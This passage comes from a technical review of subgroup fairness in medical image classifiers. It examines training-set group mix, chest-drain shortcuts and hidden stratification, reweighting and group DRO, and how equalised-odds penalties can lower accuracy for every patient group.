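Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the total number. The coefficient $\sigma_g^2$ describes what the model can learn only from group $g$'s examples, and $\tau_g^2$ describes what it can learn from any group's examples. (This $\tau_g$ is unrelated to overlap.) The level $\delta_g$ remains no matter how much data there is.

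For example, a scanner might add a constant to every measurement. A model needs images from that scanner to learn the constant, but images from any scanner can help it learn what the disease looks like. If both coefficients are 1, both exponents are 0.5 and $\delta_g$ is 0.10, a group with 100 of 1,000 examples has an error of 0.232. Adding 800 examples from other groups lowers the error to 0.224, while adding 800 from the group itself lowers it to 0.157. Reweighting the existing examples changes neither $n_g$ nor $n$.

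In this model, a training set with the same mix as the population isn't necessarily the best one, even for average error. For example, if a group makes up 10% of patients, and if the coefficients $\sigma_g$ are equal and $p = 1$, average error is lowest when the group makes up 25% of the training set. This is because the first few examples from a small group reduce average error more than additional examples from the majority do.

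Rolf and colleagues always trained on 4,092 skin images labelled benign or malignant, but varied the share from patients aged 55 or over. Average performance across the population became much worse when this share fell below 20%. Resampling and group DRO helped most when one age group was almost absent, and their advantage over ERM shrank near the best mix. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers retuned these two methods for each mix but used the same settings for ERM throughout.

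The fitted curves suggested that older patients gained almost nothing from younger patients' images, while younger patients gained from images from both groups. Such estimates are unstable. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the same formula to MIMIC-CXR, one coefficient was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746.

### Two studies of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 conditions in the NIH collection of chest X-rays. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training set. The total stayed at 48,568 images, and men and women had the same number of images with each condition. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

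Networks tested on one sex did worse when trained only on the other sex than when trained only on the same sex. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than when it made up 50%. Raising its share from 50% to 100% doubled the number of images from that sex but made no significant difference. Either the extra images added little, or losing the other sex's images roughly offset their benefit.

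In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models on NIH and CheXpert images, using training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. They kept one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184. They found that the share of women affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but often did not determine which sex had the higher AUROC. Researchers sometimes cite the study as evidence that the share of women hardly matters, but its conclusion is more limited than that.

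For pneumothorax in the NIH images, the networks did better on men at every ratio of men to women in the training data, even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, they did better on women. Cropping out the lower two fifths of each image, to remove the breasts, did not close the gap. When Weng and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and tested them on the other, they found a large gap only when the test images came from NIH. Something about the NIH images or their labels seems to cause the gap, possibly chest drains, which *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links to errors in pneumothorax classification.

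The two studies are compatible. Larrazabal and colleagues tested how results for each sex changed with the proportion of women in the training images, while Weng and colleagues mainly compared results for women and men when that proportion was fixed. More images of women can improve a network's results for women without making them as good as its results for men.

### The latent separation hypothesis

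In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to predict when the mix of groups in the training data matters. They trained a network on a random part of each dataset and then fine-tuned it on eleven training sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They ran each fine-tuning nine times and fitted a straight line to the group's *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, against its share. A slope of 0.10 means that the group's balanced accuracy rises by 10 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%.

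The task was to detect pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR and malignancy in HAM10000. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.14. The table gives the average slope of the two groups for each attribute.

| Dataset and attribute | Fine-tuning the whole network | Fine-tuning the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, frontal or lateral view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR, portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
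| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| HAM10000, source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| HAM10000, sex | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| HAM10000, random groups | −0.010 | −0.001 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the share of each sex or race made almost no difference. Even at a share of 0%, the network had already seen the group, because its initial training included more than 33,000 X-rays from all groups. Larrazabal and colleagues' networks had seen no X-rays of the missing sex, which may be why the mix mattered more in their study. In HAM10000, where the initial training used only 2,000 images, the share of each sex had a clear effect.

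The researchers first tested three simpler explanations. A group might benefit more from extra images if it was rare in the initial training data, if the network initially performed badly on it, or if one label was much more common than the other. None predicted the slopes in every dataset. But initial accuracy correlated significantly with the slopes in two of the three real datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, so it may still matter.

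One proposed explanation is the *latent separation hypothesis*. Suppose the features just before a network's last layer are similar for men and women with an effusion, and also similar for men and women without one. A rule learned from men will then also work for women. Frontal and lateral X-rays show an effusion differently, so a network is more likely to need examples of each.

For example, the researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell odd from even. The network's features for high and low digits were about twice as far apart as those for red and green digits. Leaving one colour out of fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy, but fine-tuning on only low digits sharply reduced accuracy on high ones.

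#### A bound on the change in accuracy

Alloula and colleagues prove part of the hypothesis for networks with fixed features. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the total variation distance between the two groups' features is at most $\varepsilon$. Take two last-layer classifiers trained on different mixes. For each group $a$,

$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

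where the last term is the difference in their accuracy on all patients. The proof is short. Among patients with the disease, the features of each group differ from those of all patients by at most $\varepsilon$, so a classifier's sensitivity for the group is within $\varepsilon$ of its overall sensitivity. The same is true of specificity. Each classifier can therefore add at most $\varepsilon$ to the difference.

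The bound is true for balanced accuracy, which the proof in the appendix uses, but not always for ordinary accuracy. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B have the disease, the groups are equally large, and their features are identical among patients with the same diagnosis. Then $\varepsilon$ is zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, group A | Balanced accuracy, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
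| Always positive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Always negative | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

For ordinary accuracy, the bound would allow no difference within group A, but the actual difference is 0.8. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases, as the bound requires. Ordinary accuracy also satisfies the bound if the disease is equally common in both groups, but in practice it often isn't. In MIMIC-CXR, 16% of the younger group had an effusion, compared with 28% of those over 60, and the rates were 11% for fixed scanners and 35% for portable ones.

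Even for balanced accuracy, the distance between two groups' features only sets an upper limit on the effect of the mix. The effect can be small even when the distance is large, because features can differ in ways that don't affect the diagnosis. For example, frontal and lateral views had very different features, yet fine-tuning the last layer gave a slope of only 0.001.

Measuring $\varepsilon$ is also difficult. The researchers calculated the distance along one direction of the feature space at a time and averaged the results, which can miss differences in how features combine. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, but always match in one group and always differ in the other. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, so the measured distance is 0, although the true distance is 1. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the measured distance. In HAM10000, even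 randomly chosen groups had a measured distance above 0.25, which is large enough for the bound to allow balanced accuracy to change by 50 points or more.

#### Is separation the cause?

Attributes with greater separation tended to show a stronger effect of the mix on the loss. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. HAM10000 contributes only five attributes, so a correlation on that dataset must exceed 0.88 to be significant.

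These correlations use the loss, which the bound doesn't cover. The loss can change just because the disease is more common in one group. Fine-tuning a network mainly on portable X-rays, where effusions are more common, raises the probabilities it predicts. Those probabilities are then too high for patients X-rayed on fixed scanners, even if the network ranks them just as well. Several results fit this explanation. Effusions were more common in patients lying down (35%) than in upright patients (20%), and when the researchers fine-tuned the last layer with different shares of the two groups, the loss changed slightly but the AUROC did not.

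The researchers tried to test the mechanism directly by training a network with a penalty on the distance between the features of frontal and lateral X-rays. The average measured distance across five attributes fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope fell from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty damaged the network's ability to recognise the disease. The theorem can't explain the lower slope, because it still allows any change at a distance of 0.87. The hypothesis remains plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that reduced separation caused the lower slope.

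#### Predicting which attributes to balance

The hypothesis could be useful even if separation is only a marker of something else, because researchers can measure separation before training a classifier. Alloula and colleagues did this for MIMIC-CXR images, using features from two chest X-ray foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Imaging attributes such as view and scanner type were the most separated, followed by age, ethnicity and sex, so the researchers predicted that balancing would matter most for the imaging attributes.

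They then trained a last layer on different mixes of 16,000 images. Balancing by view or scanner type raised the average accuracy of the groups by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The results were similar when they also adjusted a small number of parameters inside CheXagent.

This could explain some of the ties in the chest X-ray benchmarks, which usually group patients by sex, race or age. If replacing all of a group's images with images of other patients barely changes the group's results, giving those images more weight probably won't improve the results much. The same benchmarks might show a benefit from balancing if they grouped X-rays by view or scanner. The explanation doesn't apply to shortcuts, where changing group weights can change which features a network relies on.

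### Separating weight from data

Researchers could test this by changing the same training set in three separate runs: putting more weight on the small group, adding new patients from that group, or adding the same number of new patients from other groups. If only new patients from the small group help, that group has too little data, and more weight can't make up for it. If more weight helps about as much as those new patients, training with ERM had not made full use of the existing images. If patients from other groups help as much as patients from the small group, the size of the dataset matters more than its balance.

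If none of the changes helps, the group's images may be too hard or its labels too unreliable, or the model may already have learned what it can from this kind of data. Researchers can run such a test without collecting new data by holding back some existing patients and adding them later, as long as they add whole patients and not extra images of people already in the training set.

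## What if the chosen groups are not the cause of the errors?

Weng and colleagues found a performance gap between men and women in pneumothorax classification, which remained after balancing the sexes in the data and cropping out the breasts. *Slicing Through Bias*, by Olesen, Weng and colleagues, traced much of the gap to chest drains, which neither step addresses.

They used a *slice discovery method*, which searches for clusters of similar images on which a network does badly. Their method took the features that the network computes just before its final score, reduced them to 128 numbers per image, and clustered the images with and without pneumothorax separately. It then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label. The best and worst clusters differed in how many images showed a drain. In both sexes, the network gave higher scores to images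 with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

Drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Images showing a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A network that relies on drains will miss more cases in women in the NIH images and raise more false alarms in men in CheXpert. This fits Weng and colleagues' puzzling result that networks did better on men in the NIH images and on women in CheXpert.

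The imaginary network from the first section detects 95% of cases with a drain and 45% of those without. With the NIH figures, its sensitivity would be 70% for men and 66% for women, even though it is equally sensitive for both sexes when a drain is present and when one is absent. Giving women more weight in training would not teach it to ignore drains, because drains predict pneumothorax in women too.

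To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared AUROC between the sexes in CheXpert. The difference was significant with the natural mix of chest drains (p < 0.001), but not when drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the ten results behind each comparison came from random splits of the same data, so they are not independent, and some of the drain labels came from non-experts.

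A second, more tentative case is atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where the clusters differed in how many images showed ECG wires. Among images without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. The researchers suggest that wires explain the sex gap for this diagnosis, but they did not report how common wires were in each sex.

### Hidden stratification

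*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named the general problem. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain distinct, unlabelled kinds of case, and that a model may do badly on some of them while its overall results look good.

Their main example was drains. A network trained on the NIH images had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The untreated cases are the dangerous ones, and they made up only 20% of the cases in this test set. The labels that Olesen and colleagues used put drains in fewer than half of the NIH cases, so the true share of untreated cases is uncertain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a later study that found the same pattern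 in both NIH and CheXpert.

A model can do worse on a hidden group without relying on a shortcut. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. On X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to fingers, AUROC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware but 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so giving that group more weight in training would partly mean giving more weight to wrong labels.

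Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but this takes a lot of work and misses any they don't think of. A radiologist can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the drains were found. A clustering algorithm can also propose groups for a person to inspect. On the NIH images, simple clustering found a high-error cluster, in which 17% of cases had drains, and a low-error cluster, in which 84% did, but it found nothing useful on the arm X-rays.

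### The same bias with different groups

Alloula and colleagues tested how much the choice of groups matters. They built four datasets with a known shortcut and trained 306 models, changing the groups while keeping the bias the same.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Second attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
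| CheXpert | Pleural effusion | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Blonde hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | Toxicity | Gender | Religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of examples with one value of the second attribute and in 80% of examples with the other. In CheXpert, a match means that the patient has both an effusion and a pacemaker, or neither. On a random split, a network that predicted effusion from pacemakers alone would therefore be right for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. Researchers without pacemaker labels would see a 15-point gap between the sexes and might well balance the data by sex or run group DRO with sex as the group.

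The unbiased test data contained every combination of label, shortcut and second attribute equally often, so the pacemaker rule would be right only half the time for either sex. Averaged over the four datasets and two reweighting methods (resampling and group DRO), grouping by the second attribute, which had shown the gap, gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.694, slightly below the 0.705 of ERM. Grouping by shortcut and label together gave 0.779.

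### How far each grouping can move the data

Reweighting can change how much each group counts, but not the mix of images inside a group. Most of the result can be predicted from this. The table uses the CheXpert example to show what share of the total weight each kind of image gets when all groups count equally.

| Images | Training data | Grouped by sex | Grouped by pacemaker and effusion | Unbiased data |
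|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sex, pacemaker matches label | 47.5% | 47.5% | 27.1% | 25% |
| First sex, no match | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 25% |
| Second sex, pacemaker matches label | 40.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Second sex, no match | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 25% |

Each sex already makes up half of the data, so balancing by sex changes nothing. Balancing by pacemaker and effusion lowers the weight of images with both or neither from 87.5% of the total to 50%, so a pacemaker no longer predicts an effusion in the reweighted data overall.

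Alloula and colleagues measure the remaining distance to the unbiased data with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If $u_i$ is the unbiased share of each kind of image and $p_i$ is its share after reweighting, then

$$\text{KL}(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_i u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

For the original training data, this is 0.25 × (−0.642 + 2.303 − 0.470 + 0.916) = 0.527. Grouping by pacemaker and effusion lowers it to 0.25 × (−0.082 + 0.916 + 0.090 − 0.470) = 0.113. The paper reports these values, but its formula for the divergence has $p$ and $u$ exchanged, which would give about 0.344 and 0.098.

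The mix-up doesn't affect the argument. For a loss between 0 and 1, a model's average losses on two mixes differ by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the same in both directions. Here, this distance falls from 0.375 to 0.171. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ for either direction of the divergence.

Other groupings give some less obvious results:

| Groups | KL divergence to the unbiased data |
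|---|---|
| Sex, effusion, or sex and effusion | 0.527 |
| Pacemaker only | 0.527 |
| Whether the pacemaker matches the label | 0.113 |
| Pacemaker and effusion | 0.113 |
| Pacemaker, effusion and sex | 0 |

Grouping images by the shortcut alone isn't enough for reweighting to work. Half of the images already show a pacemaker, so balancing by pacemaker leaves its link with effusion unchanged. But on three of the four datasets, grouping by shortcut alone did improve methods that train a separate classifier for each group. In these methods, the classifier for the pacemaker group is trained only on images with a pacemaker, so it can't use the pacemaker to tell patients apart.

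In all four datasets, test AUROC was higher for groupings with a smaller divergence. The pattern held when the shortcut in the digit images was weakened to 85% and 70%, with correlations of −0.97 for group DRO and −0.99 for resampling. Many of the groupings share the same divergence, so these correlations mainly show that groupings that break the shortcut do better than groupings that don't. The bound also does not predict whether a network will respond to the new weights during training, and a large network may not.

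### Finer groups and wrong group labels

In theory, grouping by all three attributes is ideal because it can reproduce the unbiased data exactly. But it reduces precision, because about 40 of the 3,225 CheXpert images belong to each of the two rarest combinations, and each of these images would need ten times its original weight. The effective sample size would be about 945, compared with 1,411 for the groups based on pacemaker and effusion.

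Small groups are also a problem when researchers choose between models. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels for training, but its results depended on which groups Alloula and colleagues used for model selection. On CheXpert, ERM had an AUROC of 0.740 on the unbiased data. Selecting by pacemaker and effusion gave 0.791, while selecting by all three attributes gave 0.682. But selecting by sex alone also gave 0.791, so a group unrelated to the shortcut can sometimes lead to a good model. Selecting without groups gave 0.734, no better than ERM.

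Wrong group labels damage reweighting less than one might expect. If half of the images get random labels for pacemaker and effusion, drawn in proportion to group size, the reweighted mix is halfway between the training data and the mix with correct labels. The divergence is then 0.189, still far below 0.527. But the pacemaker would match the label in 69% of the weighted data, so using it would still help the network predict the label. Methods with a separate classifier for each group were more fragile, and even a little noise in the group labels hurt them.

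### When the worst group is not the biased one

Group DRO weights groups by their loss, whether or not a shortcut causes that loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can go wrong on skin images. In the first dataset, bandages appeared on many benign lesions but no malignant ones, so the researchers added bandages to a few malignant images. They then defined four groups by diagnosis and whether a bandage was present.

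| Method | Average accuracy | Malignant with bandage | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.803 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.793 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Group DRO | 0.846 | 0.763 | 0.760 |
| Group DRO with a bonus for small groups | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.786 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 0.871 | 0.865 | 0.758 |

Group DRO helped the rare group a lot without raising its weight. The group started with the same weight as the others, and its loss soon became low, so Group DRO shifted weight to the two groups without bandages, whose losses were higher. The version that adds a bonus to the loss of small groups, as in Delzer and Bender's experiments, did keep the weight on the rare group. But the researchers chose that group because they knew about the bias, not because of its loss.

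Last-layer retraining had the highest accuracy on the rare group, malignant lesions with a bandage, but another group then had the lowest accuracy. That group may have lost little accuracy, since the two groups that were neither the rarest nor the most accurate averaged about 0.83 with ERM and 0.81 after retraining.

Just Train Twice failed here because it relies on ERM's mistakes to identify the bias, and fewer than 3% of the images it selected for extra weight showed a malignant lesion with a bandage. The rest were presumably difficult for other reasons.

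The second dataset, Fitzpatrick17k, had a bias that the researchers did not create. Malignant lesions were less common in the images of darker skin, and ERM's AUROC for them was lower there, at 0.81 compared with 0.88 for the lightest skin types. Group DRO with the bonus raised the AUROC for malignant lesions on darker skin to 0.88. But for the same skin types, AUROC for non-neoplastic conditions (those that aren't tumours) fell from 0.86 to 0.79, and average AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.78. In every model, the worst of the 18 groups was one that the researchers had not expected the bias to harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be why the bias was so hard to remove.

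### Does this explain the benchmarks?

Two of the main findings follow from this argument. Reweighting works when researchers have planted a shortcut and know where it is, but it does little when they group hospital data by sex, race or age and the errors come from something else. Balancing groups of different sizes changes each group's share of the training data, but the link between drain and diagnosis within each group stays as strong as before.

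We don't know how many of the ties this explains. Alloula and colleagues chose the shortcut, made it very strong, and tested on data without it. Few hospital datasets have a single dominant shortcut, and Olesen and colleagues warn that removing several at once is still difficult. A random split can also hide the benefit, as the chest-drain example in the first section showed.

A benchmark could answer this question for pneumothorax. Researchers would label chest drains in the NIH or CheXpert images, then train one network with groups defined by sex, one with groups defined by drain and diagnosis together, and one with random groups of the same sizes as the drain groups. They would test all three on images where drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. If only the drain groups helped, grouping by sex was the problem. If the drain groups did no better than the random ones, either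 the network did not depend on drains or reweighting could not change what it had learned.

### Finding groups without labels

Labels for such a test are rare. CheXpert has about 223,000 images, but Alloula and colleagues had pacemaker labels for only 4,862 of them. Even basic attributes are often missing. According to a review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), race or ethnicity is reported for less than 4% of the medical AI devices approved in the United States, and results by age are reported for less than 19%.

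Bissoto and colleagues clustered CheXpert images into 15 groups, using a general image model's features and the scores of a network trained to detect an enlarged heart. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 across groups based on recorded attributes. The clusters were much more strongly linked to X-ray view and the presence of medical devices than to sex or race.

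However, part of this wide range comes from the clustering method, which used the network's own scores and so could group high-scoring images together. One cluster had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, a pattern expected of any group of high-scoring images at a fixed threshold.

As a trial, the researchers ran group DRO on a cluster that contained many pacemakers. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the standard error is at least about 3 points and the gain could easily be due to chance.

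Clustering can also miss the cause of the errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so their features may contain little information about subtle differences in how a hospital took the image.

Another option is to estimate the missing attributes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, predict attributes such as age band, sex and image quality from the image, and use a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. They added these estimated groups to five existing methods on three datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but some of the baselines were weak. On HAM10000, group DRO started with a balanced accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 56% to 72% for the other four methods. On CheXpert, last-layer retraining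 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 77.7%, without the estimated groups, and adding them lowered it to 74.5%. Someone must still decide which attributes to predict, so the method would detect a problem with chest drains only if somebody had already thought to label them.

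## Why do equality constraints often make every group worse?

Even with well-chosen groups and accurate labels, a network can satisfy an equality constraint without getting better at recognising disease in anyone. In several experiments, strong constraints closed the gaps between groups by making the network worse for all of them.

### What happens as the penalty grows?

Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty weight $\lambda$ in three methods that aim for equalised odds between ethnic groups. The networks predicted "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR. One method used an adversary, one matched the groups' mean scores within each label, and one matched their whole score distributions.

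As $\lambda$ grew, the gaps in sensitivity, specificity and mean score shrank to zero. But AUROC didn't improve for any group, and any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. At the values of $\lambda$ that achieved equality, AUROC had fallen sharply for every group, cross-entropy had risen, and the scores were much less accurate as probabilities.

Pfohl and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their 2020 study of patient records. They tested six penalties at ten strengths on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, and performance fell within nearly every group. In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018), adversarial training for equalised odds across age groups lowered overall AUROC from 0.773 to 0.694. The method reduced AUROC for many groups but raised it for Hispanic patients and for patients in the "Other" race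 category.

Outside medicine, the 2022 paper *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* compared fairness methods on photographs of celebrities. Every existing method it tested lowered accuracy for both men and women. The only approach that helped the group with lower accuracy added synthetic images to the training data. With 10,000 training images, it raised that group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%. The gap in true positive rates also grew, from 23.2 to 24.7 percentage points, so the approach would count as a failure if judged only by that gap.

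A more recent experiment found less harm. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* examines networks that clean up noisy scans before a second network makes the diagnosis. The researchers added an equalised-odds penalty when fine-tuning the first network and left the second unchanged. The table shows the median change in group differences compared with using the original images.

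| Attribute | No mitigation | Reweighting | Equalised-odds penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | +24.1% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Age | −1.9% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| Race | +3.3% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The penalty removed about two thirds of the extra sex difference that reconstruction introduced. On chest X-rays, AUROC changed by less than 1%. On brain MRI, the effect on classification fairness was inconsistent, and average performance on the diagnostic tasks fell by 2.9%. These results are consistent with the penalty sweep, where the large losses came at penalty weights that achieved equality. Here, the groups remained far from equal, with differences typically about as large as with the original images.

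### Worsening the better group

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why the most accurate way to reach equality often harms the better group. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients have a disease, and a model detects 80 of the younger cases and 70 of the older ones. It calls a patient positive if the estimated risk is above 50%, and its estimates are accurate. Three changes could help close the gap:

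| Change | Cases detected | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 15 older patients with a 33% risk positive | +5 | +10 | +5 |
| Call another 25 older patients with a 20% risk positive | +5 | +20 | +15 |
| Call 8 younger patients with a 62.5% risk negative | −5 | −3 | +2 |

The first two changes raise sensitivity to 80% in both groups and add 20 errors. The first and third bring both groups to 75% and add only 7 errors. A method that maximises accuracy subject to equal sensitivity would therefore choose the first and third changes, although missing five younger patients doesn't help any older patient.

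This mechanism explains lower sensitivity only in the better group, because it raises sensitivity in the worse group. It also leaves each group's AUROC unchanged if the model only moves its thresholds.

Requiring equality at every threshold is much stricter. Pfohl and colleagues point out that the groups then need identical ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate, and so identical AUROCs. Their hospital readmission model, when trained without a penalty, had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other racial and ethnic groups. If 0.66 was the best achievable AUROC for Black patients, equality would require every other group's AUROC to fall to 0.66 or below, but it would not require Black patients' AUROC to fall.

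### Blurring the ranking within each group

A penalty on scores can make a network ignore information that helps everyone but helps one group more. Suppose a network takes two independent measurements from each X-ray. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 in healthy patients. In patients with the disease, the first measurement has a mean of 1 in both younger and older patients. The second has a mean of 1 in younger patients but 0.5 in older patients, perhaps because other conditions partly hide that sign of the disease.

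| Score | AUROC, younger | AUROC, older |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both measurements | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| First measurement only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Using only the first measurement gives the groups identical score distributions within each label, so equalised odds holds at every threshold. Predictions get worse for both groups, because the second measurement was useful for older patients too. If the network applies the same weights to everyone, a weighted sum that uses the first measurement can achieve this equality only by ignoring the second. A network given the patient's group could instead add noise to the younger patients' scores and leave the older patients' scores unchanged.

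This is a plausible explanation for the drop in AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Before they added penalties, the AUROC for "No Finding" did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, although their error rates did. Shifting one group's scores could therefore have removed much of the difference in error rates without changing either group's AUROC. The large drop suggests that the penalties damaged the ranking in ways that weren't necessary to equalize the error rates. The study didn't measure which image features the networks stopped using, so the evidence is indirect.

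Adversarial training can also destroy useful information. *FairLLaVA* (2026) studies models that write chest X-ray reports. An adversarial method scored 9.4 on GREEN, a measure of report quality, compared with 34.3 for the paper's own fairness method.

### Equality against calibration

If a model is calibrated within a group, its average score in that group equals the prevalence $\pi$ of the disease. Let $m_1$ be the average score for patients with the disease and $m_0$ the average for patients without it. Then

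$$\pi m_1 + (1-\pi)m_0 = \pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_0 = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}(1-m_1)$$

If two groups have the same $m_1$ and $m_0$ but different prevalences, the equation can hold for both only if $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$, which requires a perfect classifier.

In MIMIC-CXR, the prevalence of pneumothorax is 4.04% for White patients and 1.81% for Black patients. If images with pneumothorax score 0.30 on average in both groups, calibration requires images without it to average 0.029 for White patients and 0.013 for Black patients. A penalty for equalised odds pushes these two averages together.

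If groups had exactly the same score distribution within each label, the same score would mean different risks for different groups. At a score where White patients had a 10% risk of pneumothorax, Black patients would have a 4.6% risk. Zhang and colleagues warn that decisions based on such scores are unlikely to follow the risk thresholds in clinical guidelines.

This conflict explains why calibration must fail in at least one group when prevalence differs. Calibration can fail in every group if the scores are a compromise between the groups' true risks. Researchers could recalibrate the scores separately for each group, but this would bring back differences between the groups' average scores within each label. The conflict doesn't explain a fall in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

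A penalty can still improve the predicted probabilities of a model that was poorly calibrated. In the cardiovascular study, the Brier score improved for the whole population and for many groups, even though AUROC fell for many of them. Since the ranking worsened, the improvement probably came from better calibration.

### Constraints that don't hold on new patients

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* argues that a constraint on training error rates has nothing to correct once a large network fits every training image. Training under the constraint may still reduce the gap on new images by making the predictions less reliable. Suppose a network's error on new patients is 0.10 in one group and 0.20 in the other. Replacing half of its predictions with coin tosses would raise the errors to 0.30 and 0.35 and cut the gap in half. Anything that degrades training can have a similar effect, so this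 mechanism can explain a loss for every group. The explanation fits chest X-rays less well, because networks trained on noisy labels may still make many errors on the training images. The constraints also clearly worked on test patients in the penalty sweep, since the gaps closed.

Enforcing the constraint on held-out data avoids the problem of zero training error but creates two others. The held-out images can't be used for training, which can make the network worse for everyone, especially small groups. The smaller group may also have few positive patients, which limits how precisely any gap in sensitivity can be measured, as *KAISEN* (2026) points out for clinical risk models. The constraint may then hold on the held-out data only by chance.

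Rystrøm and colleagues calculate how much margin a minimum sensitivity needs. Let $k$ be the required sensitivity on test data, and let $m$ and $n$ be the numbers of positive validation and test images in the group. The sensitivity on validation data should be at least

$$k + z\sqrt{k(1-k)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for 95% confidence. With 60 positive images in each set, reaching 70% on the test set requires about 84% on the validation set. In their experiment on retinal images grouped by race, one method that adjusted an ensemble's decisions for equal sensitivity still had a gap of more than 11 percentage points.

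### Separating the mechanisms

Researchers could repeat the penalty sweep and report each group's ROC curve on both training images and new patients. If a group's AUROC falls even on the training images, the network has lost useful information. If AUROC stays the same and only the error rates and calibration change, the penalty has mainly shifted the scores. If the groups' training errors are near zero before the penalty is applied, there is little difference between them for the constraint to reduce.

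They could also start from the balanced network and use validation data to choose a separate threshold for each group. If this achieves the same equality on new patients with fewer errors in every group, the training method caused the extra errors, not equality itself.

### When can equality lower the average error?

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a theory by Maity and colleagues might explain their results. The theory concerns whether enforcing equality on biased training data can improve average performance in a *target population*, where the model will be used. Each group's share may differ between the training and target populations, but the theory assumes that any given model has the same error on a group in both.

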